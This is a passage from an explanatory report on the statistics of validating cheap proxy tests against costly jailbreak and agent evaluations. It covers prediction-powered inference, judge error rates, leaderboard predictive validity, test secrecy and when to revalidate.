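They note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". A poor proxy doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the margin of error wider than ignoring the proxy would. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the proxy's results by a number λ chosen to minimize the margin. If the proxy is uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the costly results alone. Even this version needs enough data. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, under which the proxy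 helps only if its correlation with the costly result exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of costly results. For n = 5, the threshold is 0.58.

A proxy that ranks models well may save very few strong-attack runs here. Suppose that, for one model, strong attacks succeed on 40% of requests and direct prompting succeeds on 2%, all of them among the 40%. Across requests, the two results correlate at only 0.17, so using direct prompting as the proxy would save about 3% of the strong-attack runs.

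### Why corrections don't carry over to other models

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average for the population that the evaluator sampled. Costly results for five of the 25 rejected models can correct the estimated average for all 25, but they aren't enough to certify any single model, and they don't apply to a model released next month. If that model has a new filter, its cheap and costly results may be related differently. The evaluator would need to run the costly evaluation on a random sample of requests to the new model.

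*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a borrowed correction can fail. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.38 for Qwen but by only 0.09 for Gemma.

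| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model (PPI++) | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which magnifies any mismatch when that difference is small. Using separate labels for each model restored the right order, but the estimate was still too high and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the conclusion when they are poor, instead of looking for a better formula.

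More proxy verdicts can't replace trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone don't reveal whether the judge prefers a longer answer for its quality or its length. You can test for this with a few trusted labels, but only for a particular judge and task.

For a pass-or-fail decision, the evaluator can correct the threshold instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets the threshold at the rate the judge would measure, on average, for a model exactly at the limit. If the limit on harmful replies is 10% and the judge has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 12.5%. The model passes only if its measured rate is below this threshold by more than the uncertainty in the measured rate and in the judge's error rates.

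### Predictive validity for agent leaderboards

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the makers of agent benchmarks should check whether their rankings carry over to new conditions. It defines *predictive validity* as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks outside it. It proposes three tests of increasing difficulty: a random set of held-out tasks, a whole category of tasks that the ranking didn't cover, and reworded tasks with irrelevant details added.

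Much of their evidence comes from a 2025 competition for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Teams competed on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving other types of equipment.

| Track | Teams | Distinct public scores | Average change on hidden scenarios | Spearman correlation |
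|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 8 | −11.3 points | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 5 | −1.4 points | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. These changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because each scenario is worth nine points and a score on 11 independent scenarios has a standard error of about 15 points from chance alone. Every team also used the same Llama model, and execution teams could change only how the system carried out a fixed plan. Eleven scenarios may be too few to rank 13 systems this similar, in which case no hidden test could have agreed with the public one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives an interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution track and calls the result only suggestive. It also cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between six other agent benchmarks.

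Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues list four conditions under which they would accept that they were wrong. In one, the correlation reaches 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, and they would then regard their concern as moot. They do not propose 0.85 as a pass mark for proxies. The condition is a weaker check on their claim than it should be, because a short or noisy test will give a correlation below 0.85 even if the true ranking carries over perfectly. Another condition requires the proposed ranking to change the top ten, with an overlap score below 0.85. Replacing a single agent is enough to meet it, since two lists that share nine of ten agents score 9/11, or 0.82.

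They also suggest scoring each agent by its average result, minus penalties for uneven results and for a rank that varies between tests. The formula as written penalizes a rise in rank under new conditions as much as an equal fall. They haven't settled the formula or tested the proposal, and they have no data on how well any of the rankings predict performance in real use.

### Does a fixed threshold make sense?

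Researchers have used many cut-offs. Perlitz and colleagues cite one study that required 0.8 for both rank and score correlations and another that required 0.7 for rank correlations. Qian and colleagues call a Kendall's tau above 0.7 high. A cut-off for one correlation measure can't be applied directly to another. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, a tau of 0.7 went with a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a tau of about 0.66, far below the 0.9 that retrieval researchers expect. At that tau, about one pair in six is in the wrong order.

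Perlitz and colleagues consider fixed thresholds misleading and recommend a relative one. The evaluator measures how well many benchmarks agree with the same reference, and accepts a new benchmark unless its agreement score is more than one standard deviation below their average. This adjusts for the panel, but if the scores are normally distributed, 84% of benchmarks will pass even if they all agree poorly with the reference. The method also needs many comparable proxies, which jailbreak researchers don't have.

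Evaluators can keep themselves from changing the standard after seeing the results by setting a limit in advance, in units that matter to the decision at hand. A company choosing a model might require selection regret below five percentage points. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) uses the smallest gap between two models at which a short test agrees with the full one in 80% of comparisons. A safety team can compare that gap with the differences between its own candidates. A universal cut-off for the coefficient would also prevent evaluators from changing the standard, which is the best argument for it, but it would be too strict for shortlisting and too lenient for choosing between close rivals.

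### Keeping a test private

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to optimise for, and MLCommons withholds the attacks and the judge behind its jailbreak benchmark. It is more important to protect the reference evaluation than the proxy. If developers train on a public proxy, a private reference evaluation can still reveal that the proxy no longer agrees with it. If developers train on both, the rankings may still agree even though neither test measures safety. Secrecy offers limited protection, because testing a hosted model means sending the requests to its developer, and the constant reply that topped AlpacaEval worked without access to the test questions.

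Publishing a test's materials and scoring records, not just its ranking, helps outsiders find mistakes. The organisers of the 2025 agent competition meant one part of the score to count for 10%, but recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the rest ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points per track. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues also varied this scale and the weights of the two tracks in 80 combinations, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. Readers can check this because the formula, scenarios and scoring records are public.

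A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring method, the judge's measured error rates and each model's results, but keep the current requests and attacks private until new ones replace them. Independent auditors could inspect the private material in the meantime. This still favours organisations that can afford to keep writing new tests. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* raises the same concern about its own proposal and suggests that the research community maintain shared test material.

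### When to validate again

Some changes should prompt a new validation immediately:

- a developer introduces a new kind of filter or safety training
- the evaluator changes the judge, the requests or the number of attempts
- a new attack succeeds against models that the reference evaluation rated as robust
- candidates score outside the range of the original panel, or several tie at zero
- developers start to report the proxy score or use it in training

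Other changes leave no sign, so the evaluator should keep sampling rejected models in every round. Before each costly run, the calibration curve gives a 95% prediction interval for the result. If the curve still holds and the models are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five sampled models falls outside its interval, but only about a 2% chance that two or more do. Two misses in one round are therefore a good reason to stop relying on the proxy until it is validated again.
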